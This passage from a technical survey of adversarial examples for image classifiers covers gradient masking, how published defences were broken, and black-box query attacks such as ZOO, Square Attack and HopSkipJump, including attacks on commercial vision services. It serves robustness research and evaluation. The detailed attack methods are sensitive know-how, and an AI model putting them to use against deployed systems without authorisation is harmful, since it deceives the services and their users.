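DeepFool, an earlier attack, applies the estimate repeatedly. At each step, it treats the network as linear and moves to where the nearest boundary would be, stopping when the network's answer changes. The linear approximation was good enough to find adversarial examples, but not the closest ones. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's examples were an average distance of 0.85 from the original images, compared with 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's own attack with the easiest target label.

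Carlini and Wagner also measured the target label's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, for 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit's correlation with a straight line was above 0.9. This is limited evidence that the slope is constant, since the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line although its slope rises from 0 to 2. But an attacker only needs the logit to keep rising. Mądry and colleagues found that as larger changes were allowed, successful ones resembled the original gradient less and less, and some pointed partly against it. Recomputing the gradient therefore helps most when large changes are allowed.

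### Networks with random weights

Several theorems show that the gradient is a good guide to adversarial inputs in networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied a network with one hidden layer, first-layer weights of variance 1/d, and a d-dimensional input of length √d. They proved that one gradient step of roughly constant length changes the sign of the network's score with high probability. As d grows, the length of that step relative to the input's length approaches zero.

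With ReLU units and no offsets, doubling the input doubles the score, so f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. The estimated step length, |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, is therefore the size of the input's component along the gradient. With random weights, the gradient's direction is random, and an input of length √d has a component of about 1 along it. The component is below 2 in about 95% of cases. A component of 2 is 3.6% of the length of a CIFAR-10 input and 0.5% of the length of an ImageNet input.

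The gradient also has to stay nearly constant over this distance. It changes only when units switch on or off. In a wide network with 3,072 inputs, a step of length 1 turns the input by only 1/55 of a radian, which switches about one unit in 170 and changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length. Most of the proof shows that no direction the attacker might take changes the gradient much more than this.

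Their theorem covers ReLU networks with somewhat more than d hidden units, up to a number that grows almost exponentially with a power of d. In experiments with one hidden layer, a single gradient step of limited size changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once d and h were both above 50. Deeper networks behaved the same way but needed larger d and h.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. The required step is still of order 1/√d relative to the input, but its constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network can give nearly the same output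 for every input, so no perturbation changes the output much. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed a broad class of activation functions. Their proof requires the score to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the one direction the attacker uses.

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, returned to concentration of measure to prove that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. Rotating the input's channels (the numbers it holds at each position) has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random filters, and all rotations of these filters are equally likely. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that f(−x) = −f(x), half of the rotations give a positive score and half give a negative one. By concentration of measure, almost every rotation is then close to one that gives the opposite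 sign, so a small rotation of the input can change the answer. A second theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

Daniely's limit on the size of the change, relative to the input, falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of channels. A colour photograph has only three channels, too few for the theorem to rule anything out. The theorem is more informative when the first layer reads separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels, because each patch then counts as one position with 768 channels. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one doesn't provide a method for finding the change.

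These theorems concern changes of prediction rather than errors, because an untrained network has not learned any correct answers. They show that a network can be sensitive to tiny changes in its input, and easy to attack with one gradient step, before it has processed any data, so overfitting and a shortage of examples cannot be the cause at that stage. Training has to remove this sensitivity, but ordinary training can leave it in place in directions where the data do not vary, as the section on undetermined directions described. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks in general remain as close to linear as they were before training.

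## Whether a model without usable gradients is safer

Nearly all the attacks in the previous section follow a gradient. Gradients might cause the vulnerability, in which case a model without them would have few adversarial examples near ordinary images, or they might only make adversarial examples easier to find. Studying models that have no gradient to follow can show which explanation is right.

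### Decision trees

A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a fixed threshold, and each result determines which comparison comes next. The comparisons end at a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds the numbers from many trees and chooses a class from the total. The total changes only in jumps, when a pixel crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

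Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Their ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, misclassified 0.25% of test digits, as did their neural network. Yet the tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool under every measure of distance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trees, because they computed the smallest change that would fool the tree ensembles but had only a gradient search for the neural network, and that search may have missed smaller changes.

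The exact search for trees uses a 0-or-1 variable for each comparison and a variable for each leaf to represent whether the image reaches it. Linear constraints keep the comparisons consistent (a pixel below 0.2 is also below 0.5), allow one leaf per tree, and require the sum of the leaf values to have the wrong sign. A standard solver then finds the image closest to the original that meets the constraints. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

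*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compared this method with faster ones on boosted trees trained on all ten MNIST digits.

| Search | Average ℓ∞ change found | Time per digit |
|---|---|---|
| SignOPT, which sees only the model's labels | 0.195 | 3.7 seconds |
| Cube, which tries random changes | 0.056 | 4.4 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues' search over leaves | 0.029 | 0.24 seconds |
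| Exact search | 0.014 | 375 seconds |

The true average distance to the nearest adversarial example is less than four of the 255 brightness steps. A tester using only SignOPT would have overestimated it 14-fold. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) instead computes a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial example can exist. For boosted trees on MNIST, that bound averaged 0.011.

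The search over leaves is fast because all images that reach the same leaves fill a box and get the same classification. The search starts from any misclassified image and changes one leaf at a time, moving to a box whose images are still misclassified but which lies closer to the original. The attacker uses the structure of the trees to guide the search, as an attacker on a network uses the gradient. An attacker can also use the gradient of another model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of adversarial examples made for logistic regression.

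Trees are fragile because ordinary training chooses thresholds that separate the classes well, regardless of how close the training images lie to them. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points. One threshold classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker can make every answer wrong. Another threshold classifies only seven correctly, but it still classifies seven correctly after the attack. The paper's training method scores each threshold by approximately how well it separates the classes under the worst attack. For images of 2s and 6s, this raised the average smallest ℓ∞ change that causes an error from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Neither the ordinary tree ensemble nor the robust one has a usable gradient, so the fivefold difference must come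 from where training put the thresholds.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier also has no useful gradient, since its answer depends only on which training image is closest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, computed its smallest adversarial changes exactly. For each training image of a wrong class, they looked for the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to that image as to any image of the correct class. Each search is a convex quadratic program, which a computer can solve efficiently, and the smallest of the solutions is the smallest adversarial change for that input.

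On MNIST, adversarial perturbations for the nearest-neighbour classifier had an average ℓ2 length of 1.49, about 35 times the 0.043 that Zhang and colleagues found for boosted trees. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, an attacker could fool the nearest-neighbour classifier on 27% of digits and an ordinary neural network on at least 82%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the figures were 78% and 82%, so the nearest-neighbour classifier lost most of its advantage.

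The exact result also casts doubt on the 78% accuracy that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reported for a nearest-neighbour classifier at a budget of 0.5, under attacks designed for a neural network. If the exact limit on accuracy is about 73% at a budget of only 0.1, those attacks must have missed many adversarial examples.

A nearest-neighbour classifier can be robust because changing an input by some length changes its distance to any training image by at most that length. Suppose the closest training image of the correct class is 5 away from the input, and the closest of any other class is 6 away. After any change shorter than 0.5, the first distance is still below 5.5 and the second is still above 5.5, so the answer stays the same. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, tested the method on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, where guessing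 would be right half the time.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary network | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Network with tuned ℓ∞ adversarial training | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |

The nearest-neighbour figures are exact, but the network figures come mainly from one gradient attack and may be too high. Even so, a classifier that misclassifies a quarter of clean images when choosing between two classes is of little use, and Hagai and Weiss do not recommend it for photographs.

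The first claim is therefore wrong, since trees without gradients can be more fragile than networks, and another model without gradients can be more robust.

### Hiding the gradient

A defender can also make an ordinary network's gradients useless without moving its decision boundary much. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Take an image with a single pixel x, and a smooth score of 0.55 − x that means "cat" when positive and "dog" when negative. At x = 0.48 the slope is −1, which tells the attacker to brighten the pixel, and the boundary is 0.07 away. Now suppose the defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before computing the score:

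| Pixel x | Smooth score | Score after rounding | Slope after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.56 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0 |

A gradient attack on the rounded score stays at 0.48 because the slope there is zero, but the answer still changes at 0.55. An attacker who computes the slope without the rounding and follows it in steps of 0.02 gets "dog" on the fourth step.

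Saturation can have the same effect without any rounding by the defender. The gradient of the usual training loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. In a two-class network, once the correct logit leads by more than about 17, 32-bit arithmetic stores that probability as 1, and the computed gradient can be exactly zero. Defensive distillation worked largely this way. It trained the network with its logits divided by a large constant, then removed the division, which made the logits much larger and saturated the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoided the problem by using the logits directly.

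A random defence makes the gradient noisy. If the true slope is −1 and the defence adds an error with standard deviation 3, a single measurement has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 100 measurements has the wrong sign about once in 2,300 attempts.

### The defences of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

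| Defence | Why gradient attacks failed | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns colour values into steps | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches, and similar transformations | Not differentiable, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | Gradient vanishes over a long computation | 46% | 9% |

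The general method is to replace whatever blocks the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For a step such as rounding, the attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass and uses the smooth approximation only in the backward pass. Using the approximation in both passes worked much less well, or not at all, because the attacker was then attacking a different model. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Ten draws per step were enough against one defence that randomly switched off units. Each gradient is only approximate, but following them over many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

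Thermometer encoding was meant to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Under the new attack, a network with this encoding was not measurably more robust than an ordinary one. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, the reported robust accuracy was 80%, which the new attack cut to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%, probably because the encoding had forced its designers to train against a weaker attack.

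The two methods that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the reported robustness of either.

They also listed signs that an evaluation has been misled by masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated steps. The longer search is probably getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
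- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, although it allows every change that the smaller one did.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign, since adversarial examples made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' own white-box attack had left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list of signs may not catch every case. They also argue that slowing the attacker down does not make a model robust, because an adversarial example that takes ten seconds to find instead of one is just as close to the original input.

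### When removing information helps

Rounding can protect a model if it erases the perturbation as well as the gradient, as thresholding does on MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits. On a photograph, the same step can help the attacker. With a threshold of 0.5, raising a colour value from 0.48 to 0.5 changes the rounded value from 0 to 1. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could flip about 6% of them, or 193 of 3,072. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried more careful versions that fit the allowed values to the dataset. They found that these also resisted strong attacks poorly, and concluded that the approach is unlikely to work except on the simplest datasets.

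The results for trees fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that robust training increased the smallest ℓ∞ change needed to change a prediction 19-fold on MNIST, where most pixel values are far from a threshold near mid-grey. The increase was about sixfold on Fashion-MNIST, whose images contain many greys, although the training settings may also have differed.

### Checking defences in 2025 and 2026

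Gradient masking still misleads evaluations, sometimes without anyone intending it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on paper ballots that became so confident after training that the gradients used by attacks were exactly zero. A modified loss based on gaps between logits overcame this problem. On another network, the attack's success did not rise steadily with its budget, which is similar to the last warning sign.

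Tests of tree ensembles can be misleading in a similar way. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested classifiers used in cybersecurity with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from a model's outputs on slightly different inputs. One tree ensemble scored 0.977 under ZOO, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Retraining it on adversarial examples from a random search lowered the score to 0.928. The paper attributes the drop to the retrained model's smoother output, which made ZOO's gradient estimates more useful, so the original score was partly due to the attack's failure.

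A good control is to give the attack a gradient that contains no information, such as random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this with defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Against one of them, the attack worked about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which is strong evidence that the real gradient was useless and that the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Other compression methods, which reconstruct more realistic images, seemed to be robust for reasons other than masking, since their advantage grew with realism while the amount of masking stayed about the same.

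Another check compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by moving the input slightly. *DRIFT* (2025) ran this check on a defence for ImageNet classifiers, in ten random directions per image, and found close agreement. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the gradients are usable, because the two slopes also agree when both are zero, as they are at 0.48 on the rounded score above. *DRIFT* also checked that the gradients were neither extremely small nor extremely large. But its test steps were at most 0.01 long, and a gradient that is accurate over that distance may still send a longer search in the wrong direction.

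The absence of warning signs is also weaker evidence about gradient masking than their presence. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector built from spiking units, which communicate in pulses, does not mask its gradients, because white-box attacks affected it strongly and examples transferred from other models did not. But the transferred examples might have failed because the detector works so differently from the models they came from. The study did not yet include query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack suite.

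*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, still counts gradient masking as an unsolved problem. It reports that some training settings make TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, look more robust than it is, and that researchers have used incorrect gradients to evaluate defences that clean images with diffusion models. No single testing procedure yet covers deterministic, random and multimodal models as well as AI agents.

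Breaking a defence has usually required an expert to study how it works and design an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this unaided, by having them write attacks on published defences for image classifiers and measuring how far each defence's accuracy falls.

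## Finding adversarial inputs by querying a hidden model

An attacker with only black-box access cannot run backpropagation through the model and must learn about it from its outputs. The number of queries needed depends mainly on what each output contains. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, compared three cases on Inception v3. They attacked ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.05 and a random wrong label as the target for each.

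| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only figures come from 100 photographs and the others from 1,000. Later methods need far fewer queries, especially when the attacker accepts any wrong label.

### Measuring one coordinate at a time

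If the model returns a score f, an attacker can measure the gradient by finite differences. This means raising one coordinate by a small amount σ, lowering it by the same amount, and comparing the two scores:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + σeᵢ) − f(x − σeᵢ)) / 2σ,

where eᵢ is 1 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Take the two-pixel network from the section on gradients, with both pixels at 0.5. Raising the first pixel to 0.51 gives a score of 0.31 and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.29, so its rate is 0.02/0.02 = 1. For the second pixel the scores are 0.302 and 0.298, and the rate is 0.2. Four queries have recovered the gradient that backpropagation found.

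The step σ has to be small. With σ = 0.03, lowering the first pixel switches the ReLU on, so the estimated rate is 1.5 instead of 1. On a smooth function, the error shrinks in proportion to σ², because curvature changes both scores by nearly the same amount and subtracting one score from the other cancels that change.

Estimating one gradient takes two queries per coordinate, or 2d queries for an input with d coordinates. That is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour image. An attack with 100 gradient steps on the larger image would need about 30 million queries.

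*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates only part of the gradient at a time. The attack picks 128 coordinates at random, uses 256 queries to estimate how quickly the function it is minimising changes with each one, adjusts only those coordinates, and repeats. The function is the same as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, except that the logits, which the service does not return, are replaced with the logarithms of the probabilities, which it does. A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and taking logarithms keeps that class from dominating the others.

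On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the network on every image when any wrong label counted as success, and in 96.8% of attempts when it had to produce a chosen label. Its untargeted changes had an average length of 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the white-box attack. Each run used up to 256,000 queries, and each image took up to nine runs to find the best balance between keeping the change small and fooling the network.

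For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched only for 32 × 32 colour patterns, which they stretched to cover the full 299 × 299 image. With at most 384,000 queries per photograph, they fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. The changes averaged 1.20 in length, about three times as long as changes found by white-box attacks. They also chose a photograph of a bagel on which this attack had failed and got the network to classify it as a "grand piano", a label to which it had originally given a probability of 0.0006%. They first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

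### Probing in random directions

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the coordinates at once, in random directions. Each step of their attack on a model that returns all its scores works as follows:

1. Draw m random directions u₁, …, u_m, where every coordinate of each is a normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each direction, query x + σu and x − σu. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, approximates the slope along u.
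3. Multiply each direction by its slope and average the results.
4. Move every coordinate a small step according to the sign of this average, and return any that have left the budget to its limit, as in projected gradient descent.

The estimate in step 3 is

ĝ = (1/m) · Σ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] · uᵢ.

The gradient estimate is correct on average. The slope along u is g₁u₁ + … + g_du_d, and multiplying it by uⱼ gives d terms. All of them average to zero except gⱼuⱼ², which averages to gⱼ.

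However, a single estimate is very inaccurate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step to test 25 directions and their opposites, on images with 268,203 colour values. Such an estimate typically points more than 89° away from the true gradient. The attack still succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of about 230 steps.

### Why a poor estimate is enough

The simplest case is a linear score whose gradient has length 1, with its slope measured along m random perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional input space. The m slopes determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by these directions, and this part is the estimate. Because the directions are random, its squared length averages m/d, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d).

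Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε, so the whole step has length ε√d. The step follows the signs of the estimate instead of the estimate itself. If the estimate's coordinates are roughly normally distributed, the cosine between the two is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The score therefore moves by

ε√d × 0.8 × √(m/d) = 0.8ε√m.

The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the image's dimension, because a larger image makes the estimate worse but gives the attacker a longer step, and the two effects cancel exactly. For ε = 8/255, moving the score by 1 takes about 1,600 directions (3,200 queries) in any image with at least that many dimensions.

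On a 224 × 224 image, the full gradient would move the score by 9.7. The attacker therefore gets a tenth of the full effect with about a hundredth of the queries needed to measure every coordinate. Guessing random sign patterns would almost never achieve that, as the section on gradients showed. Probing works better because each probe measures a slope, and the attacker can combine the slopes to estimate the gradient, while a guess only tests whether one pattern works.

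Independent random directions overlap a little, which changes the result to 0.8ε√(md/(m + d)). On the 224 × 224 image the difference is negligible. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing the score by 1 now takes about 3,300 directions, or 6,600 queries, more than measuring all 3,072 coordinates separately would take. Random directions save queries there only when a smaller change is enough. For example, changing the score by 0.5 takes about 460 directions.

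The balance also depends on the norm. With an ℓ2 budget of L, the step doesn't get longer as d grows, and using m perpendicular directions moves the score by only L√(m/d). With L = 1.74, moving the score by 1 takes about 1,000 directions for a CIFAR-10 image and 50,000 for a 224 × 224 image.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) supports the idea that a rough gradient is enough to fool a network. The researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a single sign step of ε = 0.05. They gave a random 20% of the coordinates the correct sign and the rest random signs, so about 60% of all signs were correct. If the score were linear, this step would move it only a fifth as far as a step with every sign correct. The network still misclassified more than 60% of the photographs, though that figure may include some it already got wrong.

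Real models' gradients do not have length 1, as the calculation assumes, and a score twice as steep needs only a quarter as many directions. The gradient also changes as the image is altered, so attackers spread their queries over many steps instead of making one good estimate. The errors in these estimates partly cancel from step to step, because they push a given pixel up as often as down, while the true gradient keeps pushing it the same way.

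For ε = 0.05, the linear formula predicts that changing the score by 1 takes about 1,260 queries. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 to produce a chosen label. The comparison is loose because photographs differ in how much their scores must change, and a chosen label is harder to produce than just any wrong label.

The method fails where the model's score is flat, because both queries in a pair then return the same number. The scores of decision trees are mostly flat.

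### Using what the attacker already knows

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the random-direction estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate, which is optimal when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. Reducing the number of queries much further therefore requires prior knowledge of the gradient, and they identified two kinds. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so averaging the gradient over square tiles keeps its direction roughly the same.

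The method keeps a running guess at the gradient. In each round it makes two slightly different versions of the guess, moves the image a tiny distance along each, and shifts the guess towards the version that raised the loss more. Each round takes two queries, and the guess carries over from one step of the attack to the next. Because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, the attacker stores the guess as one number per tile of pixels instead of one per pixel.

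The table gives results for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column includes only photographs on which plain random directions succeeded.

| Method | Failures | Average queries when successful | Average on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| With earlier estimates | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| With earlier estimates and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

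The last column is the fairer comparison, because a better attack also succeeds on harder photographs, which raise its average.

Tiling is one way to search a smaller space. Suppose the attacker searches only a D-dimensional set of patterns, and the best pattern in it has a cosine of c with the true gradient. Measuring m slopes within this set gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is c√(m/D), so the attacker needs c²d/D times fewer directions than in the full d-dimensional space. Tiles of 10 × 10 pixels make D a hundred times smaller than d. If the best tiled pattern had a cosine of 0.5 with the true gradient, the attacker would need 25 times fewer directions. A randomly chosen subspace doesn't reduce the number of directions, because c² is then about D/d, which makes the factor about 1.

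If the search space is too small, it may not contain an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Godfrey and colleagues restricted a gradient attack to randomly chosen coordinates and found that its success fell substantially only when it could change fewer than about 10% of them, or about 15,000 coordinates in a 224 × 224 color image. Their attacks used the true gradient, so the result indicates whether a subspace contains adversarial examples but not how many queries it takes to find one.

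Well-chosen subspaces can be much smaller. ZOO's 32 × 32 patterns have only 1.1% of the dimensions of the images it attacked, although ZOO also had no fixed limit on the size of the change. A search limited to such a small subspace can fail. For the bagel photograph, ZOO found no adversarial example among the 32 × 32 patterns. It succeeded only by starting with them and moving to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 patterns. An attack that searched the largest space from the beginning also failed.

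### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't estimate gradients. Its ℓ∞ attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour value by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a random square and sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square. It keeps the new square only if the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest shrinks. The squares start at about 5% of the image's area and get smaller as the search goes on.

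This attack differs from the hopeless random search described in the section on gradients because the score shows after every query whether the last change helped. When the score is linear, about half of the proposed changes help, and the attack keeps those so that their effects add up.

| Network | Failures, running guess with tiles | Average queries | Failures, Square Attack | Average queries | Median queries |
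|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.4% | 957 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 727 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0% | 394 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

These are untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the photographs on which the attack succeeded. The attack was less effective with an ℓ2 budget of 5, failing on 7.1% of photographs for Inception v3 and needing 1,100 queries on average.

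Much of Square Attack's efficiency comes from the shape of its changes. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. Giving each scattered pixel its own random sign raised it to 401. They argue that squares suit convolutional networks because a square contains as many complete filter positions as possible for its area. Neighbouring rates also tend to be similar, which helps. Changing a block of b coordinates moves the score in proportion to b if their rates share a sign, but only in proportion to √b if the signs are random. So Square Attack also relies on prior knowledge, which its designers built into the changes it proposes.

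Square Attack compares scores after large changes to the input, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ changes, and PGD performs poorly on it with an ℓ2 budget because of gradient masking. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD left the network's accuracy at 36.0% even after 100 random restarts, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

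### When the model returns only its top scores

Some services return scores for only a few classes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has no score to increase if that label is not among those returned for the original image.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked models that return only their top labels and scores. They start from a photograph that shows the target class, such as a dog, and gradually turn it into the photograph they want to disguise. The attack alternates between tightening the limit on how far the image may be from that photograph, as long as the target label stays in the returned list, and probing in random directions to raise the target's score. On ImageNet, the attack took about four times as many queries when the model returned only the top label and its score as when it returned all the scores.

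Ilyas and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. The service returned a list of labels that varied in length, with confidence scores that did not behave like probabilities, and Google did not publish the full set of labels. The attack produced a picture that still looked like a group of skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The method can therefore work on a real service whose design is secret, although this test used a single photograph and allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the ImageNet tests. They did not report how many queries the attack needed.

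### When the model returns only a label

A tiny change to an image usually leaves its label the same, so the differences that the earlier methods measure are nearly always zero. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a count of how often the target label appears across 50 queries, each with different random noise added to the image. This count shows how firmly the image lies inside the target class. The median number of queries for the whole attack was about 54 times as high as when the model also returned its top score.

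*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no substitute score. The attack starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original photograph, such as random noise, and moves along the decision boundary towards that photograph. At each step it makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label still differs, it tries a small step towards the original. It rejects any move that restores the original label. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should leave the label different. The attack shortens these moves when the share is much lower, and lengthens them when it is near half or higher.

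On ResNet-50, the median squared change was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, though about a third larger than that of DeepFool. Getting changes this small took an average of 1.2 million queries per photograph, but changes that a person can barely see took far fewer. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, a picture that the network still labelled a Dalmatian looked clearly like a cat.

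Defensive distillation, which only masks gradients, offered little protection. It increased the median squared change by 17% on MNIST and slightly more than doubled it on CIFAR-10, making the change there about one and a half times as long.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models run by the company Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. The attack used only the name each model returned. It changed the models' answers on the examples they showed, but these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures contained slightly visible noise.

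### Estimating the boundary's slope from labels

The Boundary Attack learns very little from a rejected move. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both kinds of answer to estimate the direction in which the boundary faces. Their attack repeats these steps:

1. Find the boundary by bisection. Query the point halfway between the current misclassified image and the original, keep the half in which the label changes, and continue until the remaining interval is tiny.
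2. Query many random points very close to this boundary point. Average their directions, counting a direction as positive if the label is wrong there and negative if it is correct.
3. Step from the boundary in the averaged direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.
4. Return to step 1 from the new point.

With the ℓ2 precision that Chen and colleagues recommend, bisection takes only about 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 × 224 image. Estimating the slope takes 100 queries in the first round, and this grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

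A two-dimensional example shows why the steps bring the image closer to the original. The original is at (0, 0), the model is wrong everywhere above the line y = 1, and the attack starts from the boundary point (3, 1), at a distance of 3.16. The first step is perpendicular to the boundary and as long as the current distance, so the attack moves straight up to (3, 4.16). Bisection back towards the original then meets the boundary at (0.72, 1), at a distance of 1.23. A second round reduces the distance to 1.07, and the shortest possible distance is 1.

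At the boundary, labels can be slightly more informative per query than measured slopes. If the boundary is flat and the point lies exactly on it, the labels of m random neighbours give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.8√(m/d), for m much smaller than d. Measuring m slopes instead would give √(m/d), but the method of Ilyas and colleagues uses two queries per slope, while a label takes one.

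Random probing works only extremely close to the boundary. In d dimensions, a random probe of length r moves only about r/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the point is much farther from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes return the same label and the attacker learns nothing from them. The attacker therefore has to keep returning to the boundary, along a path that usually starts far from the original image.

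Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the Boundary Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs, using residual networks (ResNets). The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the change after a fixed number of queries.

| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
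| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
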